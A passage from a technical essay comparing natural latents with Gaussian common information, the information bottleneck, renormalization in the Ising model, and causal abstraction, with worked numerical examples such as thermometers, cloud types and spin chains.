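and the simplest exact mediator is the true temperature. Subtracting gives $C - I = \log_2(1+\rho)$. By symmetry each side's redundancy error is half of this, or 0.424 bits when $\rho = 0.8$. As the thermometers improve and $\rho$ approaches 1, it rises to half a bit.

Surprisingly, better thermometers make the error larger. This is because, if you already have Alice's reading, Bob's doubles your data and so halves the variance of your temperature estimate. Halving the variance gives you half a bit of information, whether the thermometers are accurate to a degree or to a thousandth of a degree. Carol's coin had the same half-bit errors because the second batch doubles the number of flips.

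You can do better by letting the latent leave some of the dependence unexplained. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, found the simplest latent for any permitted mediation error $\delta$, and proved that no latent of any kind beats it. (Their proof also uses a rearranged form of the sum rule.) Let $\alpha = \sqrt{1-2^{-2\delta}}$, which is the correlation that remains between the readings once you know the latent. Putting their formula into the sum rule, most of the factors cancel, and the smallest redundancy error per side is

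$$r(\delta) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1+\rho}{1+\alpha}.$$

The redundancy errors fall fastest when the latent first leaves a little of the shared information unexplained. With $\rho = 0.8$, the readings share 0.737 bits, and leaving 0.05 bits unexplained cuts the redundancy error from 0.424 to 0.258 bits per side. The largest of the three errors is smallest at $\alpha = \rho/(1+\rho)$, where all three are equal. They are 0.159 bits at $\rho = 0.8$ and approach 0.208 bits as $\rho$ approaches 1, so for two very good thermometers no latent has all three errors below about 0.2 bits.

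These minimum errors are also lower bounds under the strict condition, because $I(X_1;\Lambda \mid X_2)$ cannot exceed $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$. However, the latents that achieve them under the weaker condition do not achieve them under the strict one. The true temperature, like the exact bias of Carol's coin, has an infinite strict redundancy error. With very good thermometers, the smallest total of the three weaker errors is about 0.62 bits, whereas rounding the temperature of a gas left a total strict error of about 1.5 bits.

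The series emphasizes that the half-bit error disappears suddenly when $\rho$ is exactly 1, since identical readings can serve as their own latent. It calls this a cliff and concludes that a fully shared concept has the largest error when agreement is nearly perfect. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on counting errors in absolute bits. At a correlation of 0.999999 the readings share about 9.5 bits, and as with Carol's coin, the error keeps shrinking as a fraction of the shared information.

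The cliff is also absent for some kinds of variable. When Alice and Bob share a single bit with 1% noise, C − I is only 0.04 bits, and it falls smoothly to zero as the noise does. The series conjectures that this difference is part of why language and the genetic code use discrete symbols.

### Several features at once

Two observers may agree closely about some features of an object and poorly about others. For normal variables, canonical correlation analysis splits the problem into independent pairs, each with its own correlation. Sula and Gastpar show how best to divide the permitted mediation error among the pairs. The solution uses a single threshold, which the series calls a waterline. The latent reduces the remaining correlation of every pair above the waterline to the waterline and leaves pairs below it unchanged.

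For example, suppose three features have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With a waterline of 0.4, the latent includes the first two features, ignores the third, and leaves about 0.32 bits of dependence unexplained. Permitting more mediation error raises the waterline, and at 0.6 the latent ignores the second feature too.

The introduction to the series announces further posts on this result and on the Gaussian case of converting stochastic latents to deterministic ones, but by November 2026 it linked to only two. Correlations between observers usually weaken with distance, so the author also predicts that shared concepts should lose their components one at a time, in sudden transitions, rather than blur. The author suggests looking for this in the internal representations of neural networks.

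Sula and Gastpar's formula supports a milder version. The list of features in the latent changes in steps, but the latent's information about each feature shrinks gradually to zero as the waterline rises to that feature's correlation. With the waterline at 0.5, the latent carries 0.21 bits about the feature whose correlation is 0.6. At 0.59 it carries 0.02 bits, and at 0.6 none. An experimenter who measured how much a network represents about each feature would see a gradual decline that reaches zero at a definite point.

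## The information bottleneck

A summary of $X$ that keeps everything relevant to $Y$ may be as large as $X$ itself, even when most of what it keeps is nearly useless. *The information bottleneck method*, by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), gives a way to make the summary much smaller by losing a little relevant information. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps all the words, but it loses the speaker's voice, which matters if you want to know who is talking. Shannon's theory of lossy compression requires you to state in advance how bad each possible distortion of the recording would be, which hardly anyone can do for speech. In the bottleneck method, you instead name a second variable $Y$, such as the words or the speaker's identity, and keep what helps predict it.

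### One number sets the exchange rate

The summary $T$ depends on $X$ alone, possibly with some added randomness. The method chooses it to minimize

$$I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the size of the summary, the second is its usefulness, and $\beta$ sets how much usefulness counts relative to size. One more bit about $X$ is worth keeping if it adds more than $1/\beta$ bits about $Y$. $T$ can't contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$, so if $\beta$ is 1 or less, no summary does better than a constant.

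Suppose there are four equally likely types of cloud, and the chance of rain is 90%, 80%, 20% or 10% depending on the type. Recording the type takes 2 bits and gives you 0.405 bits of information about whether it will rain. If you record only whether the cloud is one of the two wetter types or one of the two drier ones, the chance of rain is 85% or 15%. This takes 1 bit and gives you 0.390 bits, so the summary is half as long and loses only 0.014 bits of information about rain.

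Tishby and colleagues proved that the best summary satisfies

$$q(t \mid x) = \frac{q(t)}{Z(x,\beta)}\, 2^{-\beta D_{KL}[p(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y \mid t)]},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An input $x$ probably goes into group $t$ if the group is common and its prediction for $Y$ is close to the input's own. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the closeness, and nobody had to choose it, because it follows from the two information terms.

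The equation is circular, since the groups' predictions depend on which inputs are in them. You therefore start with a guess and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each input to the groups with the probabilities in the formula.
2. Recalculate how common each group is and what it predicts.

In the cloud example with $\beta = 3$, we can start by guessing that there are two equally common groups, a wet one with an 80% chance of rain and a dry one with a 20% chance. The 90% cloud type then goes into the wet group with probability 0.965, and the 80% type with probability 0.924. This changes the wet group's chance of rain to 81.3%. After further rounds, the two assignment probabilities converge to 0.975 and 0.940, and the wet group's chance of rain converges to 82.2%.

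Every step lowers the same quantity, so the procedure always converges, but it may stop at a summary that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Two people who start from different guesses can therefore end up with different groups.

| $\beta$ | Bits about the cloud type | Bits about rain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.753 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.390 |
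| Unlimited | 2 | 0.405 |

New groups appear at specific values of $\beta$. The wet and dry groups separate at $\beta = 2$, and the next split comes when $\beta$ is about 50, where the summary starts to distinguish the types within each group. Tishby and colleagues compare these splits to phase transitions.

### The limit of large β, and hard groups

As $\beta$ grows without limit, the optimal summary becomes the smallest one that loses no information about $Y$, which is the minimal sufficient statistic. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) points this out and adds that the philosopher Wesley Salmon described the same grouping in 1971, while trying to explain what causation is. In the cloud example, all four types stay separate because each gives a different prediction.

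Shalizi and Crutchfield call the exchange rate an ad hoc choice. They recommend the bottleneck for practical compression and causal states for learning the structure of a natural process. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) is more favorable and presents the bottleneck as a response to most distributions having no exact minimal sufficient statistic. Strictly, the minimal statistic usually exists but compresses little or nothing.

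The original method also has a flaw in its measure of size, $I(X;T)$, which doesn't count randomness in $T$ that is unrelated to $X$. In *The deterministic information bottleneck*, Strouse and Schwab (2016) ran the method on random distributions with 256 inputs and found that at low $\beta$ it tended to assign each input to all 256 groups with equal probability. The resulting summary takes 8 bits to store but contains no information about $X$. Stochastic natural latents have the same flaw.

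Strouse and Schwab replaced the first term with the summary's entropy:

$$H(T) - \beta I(T;Y).$$

The objective now penalizes randomness, so each input goes into a single group. The iterative procedure is nearly the same, but it assigns each input to the group with the highest value of $\log q(t) - \beta D_{KL}$, which favors groups that are already large. In the paper's tests, this version did almost as well as the original on the original's objective and far better on its own, and it ran two to five times faster. For the clouds, it uses one group until $\beta$ reaches about 2.6, two groups until about 70, and then all four.

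### The same errors in a different order

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the deterministic version was close in motivation to natural latents. The connection is tighter than that. Treat $X$ and $Y$ as the two observables and $T$ as the latent. Since $T$ depends only on $X$, it contains all the information $X$ has about $Y$ except what $X$ still adds once you know $T$:

$$I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y \mid T).$$

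Substituting this into Strouse and Schwab's objective gives

$$H(T) - \beta I(T;Y) = H(T \mid Y) + (\beta - 1)\,I(X;Y \mid T) - (\beta-1)\,I(X;Y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the summary. The first is the redundancy error for $Y$, and the second is the mediation error multiplied by $\beta - 1$. The redundancy error for $X$ is zero because $X$ determines $T$. So minimizing the deterministic bottleneck's objective finds the function of $X$ that comes closest to being a natural latent, with the two errors weighted equally at $\beta = 2$. The original bottleneck's objective has the same form but uses the weaker redundancy error $I(X;T \mid Y)$, so it corresponds to stochastic natural latents, while the deterministic bottleneck corresponds to deterministic ones.

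If an exact natural latent exists, both of its errors are zero, the lowest possible value. The deterministic bottleneck therefore selects it for every $\beta$ above 1, whichever observable is the target.

This case causes problems for people who use the bottleneck. When $X$ is a photograph and $Y$ is a label that the photograph fully determines, the exact natural latent is the label itself. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky et al., 2018) shows that you then can't trace the trade-off between size and usefulness by varying $\beta$. It also shows that every point on the trade-off has an uninteresting solution, such as copying the label some fraction of the time and otherwise recording nothing. Both problems persist approximately when the photograph only nearly determines the label.

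When there is no exact natural latent, a good summary under one theory can be a poor one under the other. The cloud summary with two groups has a mediation error of 0.014 bits, but its redundancy error is 0.610 bits, because one day's weather is poor evidence of which clouds were overhead. A constant, which carries no information, has a total error of only 0.405 bits, so it is a better natural latent than the summary a forecaster would want.

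Like a sufficient statistic, $T$ can't be a hidden cause such as the bias of Carol's coin or Wyner's hidden bit. Tishby and colleagues warn in a footnote that $T$ is not a hidden variable in a model of the data. They therefore have no counterpart to Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem.

### Who chooses the target?

Two people using the information bottleneck will get the same summary only if they choose the same $Y$ and the same trade-off between compression and keeping information about $Y$. Someone who wants the words in a recording and someone who wants the speaker's identity will compress it quite differently, without either being wrong.

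Wentworth's earlier account removed this freedom by taking everything "far away" as the target, which is very large but the same for everybody. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his original project proposal, he argued that information relevant to many things in many places is also likely to matter to whatever a particular agent wants.

A reader there identified the weak point, which is that the best lossy summary depends on your goals even though the best lossless one doesn't. If the information relevant far away is still too much for a mind to hold, the mind has to drop some of it, and its values may decide which parts. The reader asked how much of that information you could capture with $n$ bits, and whether the curve would have distinct regimes. This is a question about the bottleneck's trade-off curve, with the distant world as $Y$.

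*Natural Abstraction*, a post with the subtitle "Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures", shows how much the best way to store information can depend on an agent's goals. An agent sees the state of its environment, stores one of a few possible signals, and then acts on the signal alone. Any way of sorting the states into groups is the best of its size for some set of goals. David Blackwell proved that one way of storing information beats another for all possible goals only if you can compute the second from the first. The post also has an example in which the best three-way sorting and the best four-way sorting share no information, so an agent that went from three signals to four would discard its old concepts entirely. These results show that limited memory alone isn't enough to make agents form the same concepts, though they assume no structure in the environment or the goals,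 and the post goes on to add some.

Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless use a bottleneck argument for convergence, though they present it only as an intuition. They suggest that systems which predict some observables from others, with limited bandwidth at some point in between, will often come to represent natural latents. This is right when an exact natural latent exists, by the identity above. But in the cloud example, a system with one bit of bandwidth would represent wet and dry, which is not close to being a natural latent.

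Natural latents don't require a target, but you still have to choose the observables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Their two positions contain redundant information, since either one tells you the side. You can also describe the particles by their center of mass and the distance between them, which removes the redundancy because the distance tells you nothing about the side. Physicists use both descriptions. So with natural latents you choose how to divide up the system instead of choosing a target, though people may find it easier to agree on how to divide the system.

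Wentworth has also tried reintroducing a target variable. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* sketches an unpublished result about many variables that carry information about some $Y$. If we remove the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about $Y$, the total loss can't exceed $H(Y)$. With enough variables, there must therefore be a step at which removing any single remaining variable would lose almost no information about $Y$. At that step, no single variable is needed for the information the remaining variables jointly carry about $Y$.

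### Every observable as a target

A more symmetrical approach is to make each observable a target. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that this leads back to natural latents. Suppose $\Lambda$ is a function of all the observables together and has a fixed entropy. Then the latent that maximizes

$$\sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda)$$

has both the smallest mediation error and the smallest total redundancy error. The entropy sets the balance between them, as the fineness of the rounding did for Carol's coin.

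For two observables, the post's formulas for the errors add up to

$$I(X_1;X_2) + 3H(\Lambda) - 2\big[I(X_1;\Lambda) + I(X_2;\Lambda)\big].$$

Minimizing this is the same as minimizing $H(\Lambda) - \tfrac{2}{3}\sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda)$, which is Strouse and Schwab's objective with two targets and an exchange rate of two thirds. (The rate can be below 1 because a bit that both observables share counts twice.)

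Two older methods do something similar. In 2001 Nir Friedman and colleagues, including Tishby, generalized the bottleneck to any number of variables. One diagram shows which variables each summary compresses, and another shows which variables should be independent given the summaries. In one version of the method, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and the second diagram. Wentworth and Lorell measure their errors in the same way, and if the second diagram has $T$ between $X$ and $Y$, the penalty equals the mediation error.

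The other method is correlation explanation, which Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) introduced in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*. It needs no target and no prior model. It searches for latent factors that account for as much as possible of the dependence among the observables, then treats those factors as data and repeats the search, which builds a hierarchy. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of variables. For one factor, the quantity it maximizes is

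$$\sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda) - I(X_1,\ldots,X_n;\Lambda),$$

which equals the total dependence among the observables minus the mediation error. Correlation explanation is therefore a search for good mediators. It lacks the redundancy condition, so with two observables a copy of $X_1$ would get a perfect score. Ver Steeg and Galstyan prevent this by limiting the number of values a factor can take. A small factor that explains the dependence among hundreds of variables will often be recoverable from many of them separately, but nothing in the objective requires it.

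### Color names in 111 languages

One reader of Wentworth's project proposal doubted the strong form of the hypothesis because different languages categorize the world differently, and mentioned the color blue. The information bottleneck's best evidence about convergence also concerns color. It comes from *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, a 2018 study by Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Tishby.

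They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialized societies named 330 color chips, and added data for English. In their model, a speaker has a color in mind and chooses a word for it, and a listener tries to reconstruct the color from the word. $X$ is the speaker's mental representation of the color, $T$ is the word, and $Y$ is the color itself. A language with many color words lets listeners reconstruct colors more accurately but requires more bits per word.

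All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, so no vocabulary of the same complexity could have been much more accurate. Differences in $\beta$, which was only slightly above 1 in every case, explained much of the variation between them. As Zaslavsky and colleagues raised $\beta$ in the model, new color categories split off at definite points, in an order similar to that in older accounts of how color vocabularies develop. The model also predicted that categories would have soft edges and that speakers would name some regions of color space inconsistently, and the survey showed both.

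This is evidence that separate groups of people arrive at similar categories, and it explains the remaining differences with a single number. But the researchers fitted that number to each language, and they estimated how often people need to refer to each color from the same naming data. The model also gives all speakers the same color perception, and therefore the same target $Y$, so the study supports convergence only among people with similar eyes. A bee, which sees ultraviolet but not red, would have a different $Y$, and the bottleneck would give it different categories.

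### Do deep networks compress?

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small neural networks to classify 4,096 possible inputs and tracked each layer's information about the input and the label. In their measurements, the layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input over a long second one. They proposed that this compression explains why networks work well on new data. If they were right, ordinary training would push any network toward the bottleneck's summary, and we would have a reason to expect networks trained on the same task to form similar summaries.

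Andrew Saxe and colleagues soon found that the compression depended on the type of artificial neuron. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used neurons whose output flattens out for both very low and very high inputs. With rectified linear units, which are more common in practice and don't flatten out for high inputs, the compression mostly disappeared, but the networks still generalized. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023), a paper on information in the brain, describes the compression result as particular to one setup.

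The measurement also has a problem. These networks contain no randomness, so if each of the 4,096 inputs produces a slightly different pattern of activity, a layer has all 12 bits of information about the input before, during and after training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw a decline because they rounded the activity into bins, and flattened outputs fall into the same few bins. The patterns do get closer together, but mutual information doesn't depend on the distance between them.

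Kolchinsky and Tracey raised a further objection, which doesn't depend on the type of neuron, to Tishby's claim that successive layers make different trades between compression and prediction. If a network predicts the labels almost perfectly, every layer must contain nearly all the information about the label, since later layers get their information from earlier ones. So later layers can be more compressed, but not by giving up prediction.

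By 2025, defenders of the idea were changing the measure of information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, by Charles Westphal, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, redefines the bottleneck in terms of synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. Using this definition, the paper reports compression phases in many kinds of network, including ones with rectified linear units. This gives researchers a reason to continue the program, but it doesn't show that the 2017 claim was right, because that claim was about ordinary mutual information.

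## Renormalization

Physicists use renormalization to study how a material behaves on a large scale. Like Wentworth, who took the distant world as his target, they keep the information that is relevant at a distance. They repeatedly replace a detailed model with a coarser one of the same kind and track how its parameters change. Leo Kadanoff proposed the block version in 1966. Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a general method of calculation in the early 1970s and won the 1982 Nobel Prize in Physics for it.

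### Averaging over blocks

The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of atoms whose spins $s_i$ point either up (+1) or down (−1). Neighboring spins tend to align. The probability of a whole arrangement is proportional to

$$e^{K\sum s_i s_j},$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbors. The coupling $K$ is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature, so cooling the magnet raises $K$.

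To renormalize the model, you repeat these steps:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of four spins, and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the four do.
2. Find the model that gives the right probabilities for the block spins.
3. Shrink the picture until the blocks are as close together as the original spins were.

The new model usually has a different $K$, and it may have extra parameters, such as a coupling between diagonal neighbors. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms: a parameter is relevant if it grows as you repeat the steps, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same. A two-dimensional magnet starts to magnetize at its critical temperature. Near that temperature, each doubling of the block size doubles the distance from it, multiplies the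 effect of an outside magnetic field by about 3.7, and cuts the effect of the grid's shape to about a quarter. After ten doublings, the distance has grown about a thousandfold and the effect of the grid's shape has fallen by a factor of about a million.

### What physicists mean by universality

Since most parameters fade, materials that differ in nearly every detail can end up with the same large-scale model. Physicists call this universality. Plus Magazine describes how water and steam become indistinguishable at 374°C and 218 atmospheres. Just below that point, the difference between their densities shrinks in the same way as the magnetization of a magnet whose atoms can only point up or down. If you bring either system eight times closer to its critical temperature, the density difference or magnetization falls by about half.

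Universality in physics is therefore about different materials sharing one description, while the universality hypothesis is about different minds describing the same world in the same way. The first doesn't imply the second, because two people studying water could describe it with different variables even though water and a magnet follow the same law near their critical points. Universality in physics does help with Soares's question about why the world contains short summaries. If only two parameters grow, two numbers are enough to predict the large-scale behavior near the critical point.

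But these numbers are parameters of a model, so anyone who knows the model knows them, whereas a natural latent is a variable whose value the observer doesn't know. To compare them, suppose Alice has a magnet of unknown composition. Distant patches of the magnet share its parameters, including the irrelevant ones, as Carol's two batches of flips share the bias of her coin. If Alice doesn't know whether diagonal neighbors interact weakly, she can find out from any large enough patch, so a natural latent over the patches has to include the answer, but renormalization discards it. Natural latents and renormalization agree better if Alice observes a fixed number of block averages instead of individual spins, because irrelevant parameters become harder to measure as the blocks grow.

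### The one-dimensional chain

In one dimension you can do the calculation exactly. Take a long chain of spins and remove every second one. If $s_2$ sits between $s_1$ and $s_3$, adding up the probabilities for its two directions gives a factor of

$$\sum_{s_2=\pm1} e^{K s_2(s_1+s_3)} = \begin{cases} 2\cosh 2K & \text{if } s_1 = s_3,\\ 2 & \text{if } s_1 \ne s_3.\end{cases}$$

The surviving spins form a chain of the same kind, with a new coupling $K'$ that has to give the same ratio between the two cases. So $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, which rearranges to

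$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2.$$

Since $\tanh K$ is less than 1, squaring it always makes it smaller.

| Original distance between surviving neighbors | Coupling | Bits that surviving neighbors share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The chain is another game of telephone. At $K = 1$, each spin is a copy of its neighbor with a 12% chance of error, so information about any one spin is lost at large distances. In a colder chain, the information travels farther but is still lost. At $K = 3$, neighbors agree 99.75% of the time, but spins 1,024 places apart are almost independent.

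Any spin between two distant pieces of the chain mediates exactly between them, but you can't work out that spin's value from either piece. The only natural latent over very distant pieces is a constant. Ernst Ising found in his 1924 thesis that the one-dimensional model doesn't become a magnet at any temperature above absolute zero, although physicists believed it should. According to the University of Illinois' *The Renormalization Group*, interest in the model faded until 1936, when Rudolf Peierls argued that the two-dimensional model behaves differently.

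### One shared bit in two dimensions

On a square grid the critical coupling is about 0.44. If $K$ starts below this value, renormalization drives it toward zero, as in the chain. If it starts above, $K$ grows at every step, and the blocks agree with each other more and more.

At $K = 0.5$, just below the critical temperature, about 96% of the spins point the same way. The majority is equally likely to be up or down, but it is the same across the whole grid. Two spins therefore share 0.58 bits of information however far apart they are. In a chain with the same coupling, two spins only eight places apart share almost none.

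The direction of the majority, or the sign of the magnetization, is a natural latent over distant patches. A single spin leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the direction, but a patch of 1,000 spins almost always gives the right one, so redundancy holds. Given the direction, the remaining correlations fall at least tenfold for every five spins of distance, so mediation holds between well-separated patches. Like the identity of the coin drawn from the bag, the direction has only two values, and its error shrinks to almost nothing as the patches grow.

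A permanent direction requires an infinite grid, because a finite magnet will eventually flip. Some philosophers have argued that this means large-scale physics can't be reduced to small-scale physics, and Saatsi and Reutlinger argue against this view. The natural latent doesn't need an infinite grid, since its errors are already tiny in a finite one, but it does need equilibrium. A magnet that cools quickly can freeze into regions with opposite directions, and then distant patches no longer share the bit.

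At the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins halves each time the distance between them grows sixteenfold. It vanishes in the limit of infinite distance, so it counts as lost under the telephone theorem, but it fades so slowly that it affects behavior at every scale you could observe.

Wentworth and Lorell also use the Ising model as an example. They define a phase change as a change that alters which variables are natural latents, not just their values. In the magnet, the latent changes from a constant to the majority direction. Physicists already call the magnetization an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases. The definition also works well for freezing, where the position and orientation of the solid become new latents. It works less well for boiling, because you would estimate the temperature and density of a patch the same way in water and steam.

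### Letting the surroundings choose

The majority rule is an obvious way to summarize a block of spins, but for many materials nobody knows in advance what to average. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a general rule. Take a small region $V$, call everything far from it the environment $E$, and exclude a buffer zone between them. Then choose the summary $H$ of the region, with a fixed number of variables, that maximizes

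$$I(H;E).$$

The buffer is there to exclude correlations that don't reach beyond the region's immediate neighbors.

They trained neural networks to find $H$ from samples of a system, without specifying which model had produced the samples. With a single summary variable for a block of four Ising spins, the network weighted all four spins equally, which is Kadanoff's block spin. When they allowed four variables, each copied a different spin.

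Their harder test used dimers, which are links that cover a grid so that each point belongs to exactly one link. The right large-scale variables here behave like electric fields rather than dimers. Physicists had already found these variables through a clever change of variables, and the network found them from the samples. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were strongly tied to each other but to nothing else. The pairs formed a conspicuous regular pattern, but the network gave them no weight because they carried no information about distant places. Networks of the same type trained only to reproduce the data picked out different features.

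They then applied the method repeatedly to Ising grids of 128 by 128 spins, recomputing the summary at each step. The flow located the critical temperature to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent that governs how far correlations reach near that temperature as 1.0 ± 0.15. The exact value is 1.

### The link to the bottleneck

The rule closely resembles the information bottleneck with the environment as its target. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) works out the exact relationship. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method is the bottleneck with an unlimited exchange rate $\beta$ and a fixed number of values for the summary.

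They also proved that the two fields' meanings of "relevant" coincide. They placed the system on a long cylinder, with the region and the environment separated by a buffer of length $L_B$. Each local quantity, such as the magnetization or the energy, has a number $\Delta$ called its scaling dimension, and its influence across the buffer shrinks by a factor of

$$e^{-2\pi\Delta L_B/L},$$

where $L$ is the distance around the cylinder. When the buffer is long, the best summary depends on the region only through the quantity with the smallest $\Delta$, which is the most relevant one in the physicists' sense.

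In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, $\Delta$ is 1/8 for the magnetization and 1 for the energy. Across a buffer as long as the distance around the cylinder, 46% of the magnetization's influence remains but only 0.2% of the energy's. If the buffer is twice as long, 21% and 0.0003% remain. So almost all the information that one end contains about the other concerns magnetization.

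The theory also predicts the value of $\beta$ above which the bottleneck's summary contains any information. To a first approximation, this threshold is the inverse square of the strongest influence, which is about 5 for the shorter buffer and 23 for the longer one. Gordon and colleagues solved the bottleneck equations numerically for a small Ising cylinder, three spins in circumference, and found a threshold very close to the predicted value. Above the threshold, the summary depended on the magnetization at the region's edge.

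This partly answers Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection to the infinite limit in the telephone theorem. Gordon and colleagues rank quantities by how slowly they fade, so a quantity can rank first even if nothing survives forever. But their proof relies on physical systems with short-range interactions, and extending the ranking to something like a gear would take further work.

### Who had "information at a distance" first?

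Wentworth's early definition has the same layout. In Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides for a talk by Wentworth, each variable has a set of "nearby" variables, which corresponds to Koch-Janusz and Ringel's buffer. The variable's abstraction is a summary that preserves all the information the variable carries about anything outside that set. One slide lists the strengths of the separate ways in which variables vary together, and the largest is about 5,000 times the next, as you would expect if one slowly fading quantity dominates.

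The physicists Koch-Janusz and Ringel posted their paper in April 2017, about three years before Wentworth began publishing on abstraction. Gordon and colleagues posted theirs in December 2020, four months before *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Wentworth's talk takes its opening examples from statistical mechanics, but he doesn't seem to have used renormalization much.

Wentworth asked for a summary that keeps all the information relevant far away, however large the summary has to be, but Koch-Janusz and Ringel fix its size and keep as much of that information as they can. Wentworth also allowed any network of causes, while they need a system with a clear notion of distance. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that most forms of renormalization also require physicists to specify in advance how to order a system's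 details from coarse to fine, whereas the bottleneck requires only a target.

Natural latents differ more, because neither proposal requires redundancy. In the chain with $K = 1$, suppose Alice's block ends four places before the start of Bob's. If she keeps one spin, the best choice is the last spin in her block, which contains all 0.083 bits that her block shares with his. But Bob's block leaves 0.917 bits of uncertainty about that spin, so it is a much worse natural latent than a constant, whose total error is 0.083 bits. On the cold two-dimensional grid, by contrast, the same method with one two-valued summary picks the majority direction, which is a natural latent. So maximizing information about the surroundings finds a small natural latent when one exists, and otherwise finds a summary that can be determined from only one side.

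### Do different schemes agree?

The closest thing renormalization has to a second observer is a second physicist who prefers a different way of coarse-graining. One might average over blocks while the other removes the shortest-wavelength fluctuations. Greenspan and colleagues note that many such schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, and that the method is "quite forgiving in practice".

The choice still affects the result, though. If you remove every second spin from a square grid, as we did with the chain, each removal couples all four of the spin's neighbors. The resulting model is exact, but it has long-distance interactions and is hard to use. You can also describe the critical Ising model with particle-like variables called fermions instead of spins. A simple local smoothing of the fermions is a valid coarse-graining, but it mixes distant places together when you translate it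 back into spins.

The two physicists would agree on every measurable result even though their models used quite different variables. Alice and Bob are in the same position in Wentworth and Lorell's theorems. Renormalization explains why the physicists' predictions agree, but doesn't show whether one physicist's variables can be translated into the other's.

### Renormalization and neural networks

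Several physicists now want to use renormalization to interpret neural networks. *Renormalization Redux*, a post from early 2025, describes one approach that treats each layer as a coarser description of the layer before it. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) studies universality in how deep networks learn.

The 2026 agenda by Greenspan and colleagues, including Rosas and Kolchinsky, comes closest to natural latents. Its central aim is to separate scales, so that once you know a network's coarse features, changes in the fine detail can alter a chosen behavior only by a small, known amount. They describe the coarse variables as sufficient summary statistics for the finer ones. This is mediation with an error bound, much like Wentworth and Lorell's. They don't require redundancy, so a coarse feature could meet their condition even if you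 could find it in only one part of the network.

They also list ways the plan could fail. A feature may shrink under coarse-graining and still affect large-scale behavior, which physicists call dangerous irrelevance. It is also unclear what should count as distance in a network. Candidates include word position in a text, layer depth and the amount of noise in an image, and these may give different orderings from fine to coarse.

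If universality held for networks, the important features and their order of importance would stay nearly the same under small changes to the data, the starting weights or the design. That would bring the physicists' universality much closer to the universality hypothesis, with trained networks in place of minds. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason for networks to have the fixed points that produce universality in physics, and they would expect universality, if at all, only within one family of models.

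## Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed and a coarse causal model under which interventions on the two give matching results. It concerns what you can learn from a summary about the effects of intervening, whereas the theories discussed so far, from sufficient statistics to renormalization, concern what you can learn from it when you only observe. For example, a barometer's reading is a good guide to the weather, but moving the needle doesn't cause a storm.

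### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model gives each variable an equation that sets its value from other variables and from background factors outside the model. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window:

$$B_1 = E_1, \qquad B_2 = E_2, \qquad L = B_1 \text{ or } B_2 \text{ or } E_3.$$

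$B_1$ and $B_2$ indicate whether each bulb is on, $E_3$ indicates whether there is daylight, and $L$ indicates whether the room is light. If the three background factors $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are fair coin tosses, the room is light seven eighths of the time.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Removing the first bulb replaces $B_1 = E_1$ with $B_1 = 0$, written $do(B_1 = 0)$. The room is then light three quarters of the time. Observing a value is different from setting it. If you find the room dark, you know that both bulbs are off, but if you make it dark by covering the bulbs and the window, you learn nothing about the bulbs.

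Rubenstein and colleagues also give each model a list of allowed interventions. For example, someone with no curtains and no access to the switches can remove either bulb or both, but cannot change the daylight.

### Exact transformations

Suppose a physicist models every molecule in a gas, and an engineer models only its temperature and pressure. A function $\tau$ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, and a second function $\omega$ turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one. The engineer's model $Y$ is an exact transformation of the physicist's model $X$ if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

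$$\tau\big(P_X^{do(i)}\big) = P_Y^{do(\omega(i))}.$$

On the left, you intervene on the molecules, run the physicist's model, and then calculate the temperature and pressure. On the right, you translate the intervention into one on temperature and pressure, then run the engineer's model. Both routes must give the same probabilities for temperature and pressure.

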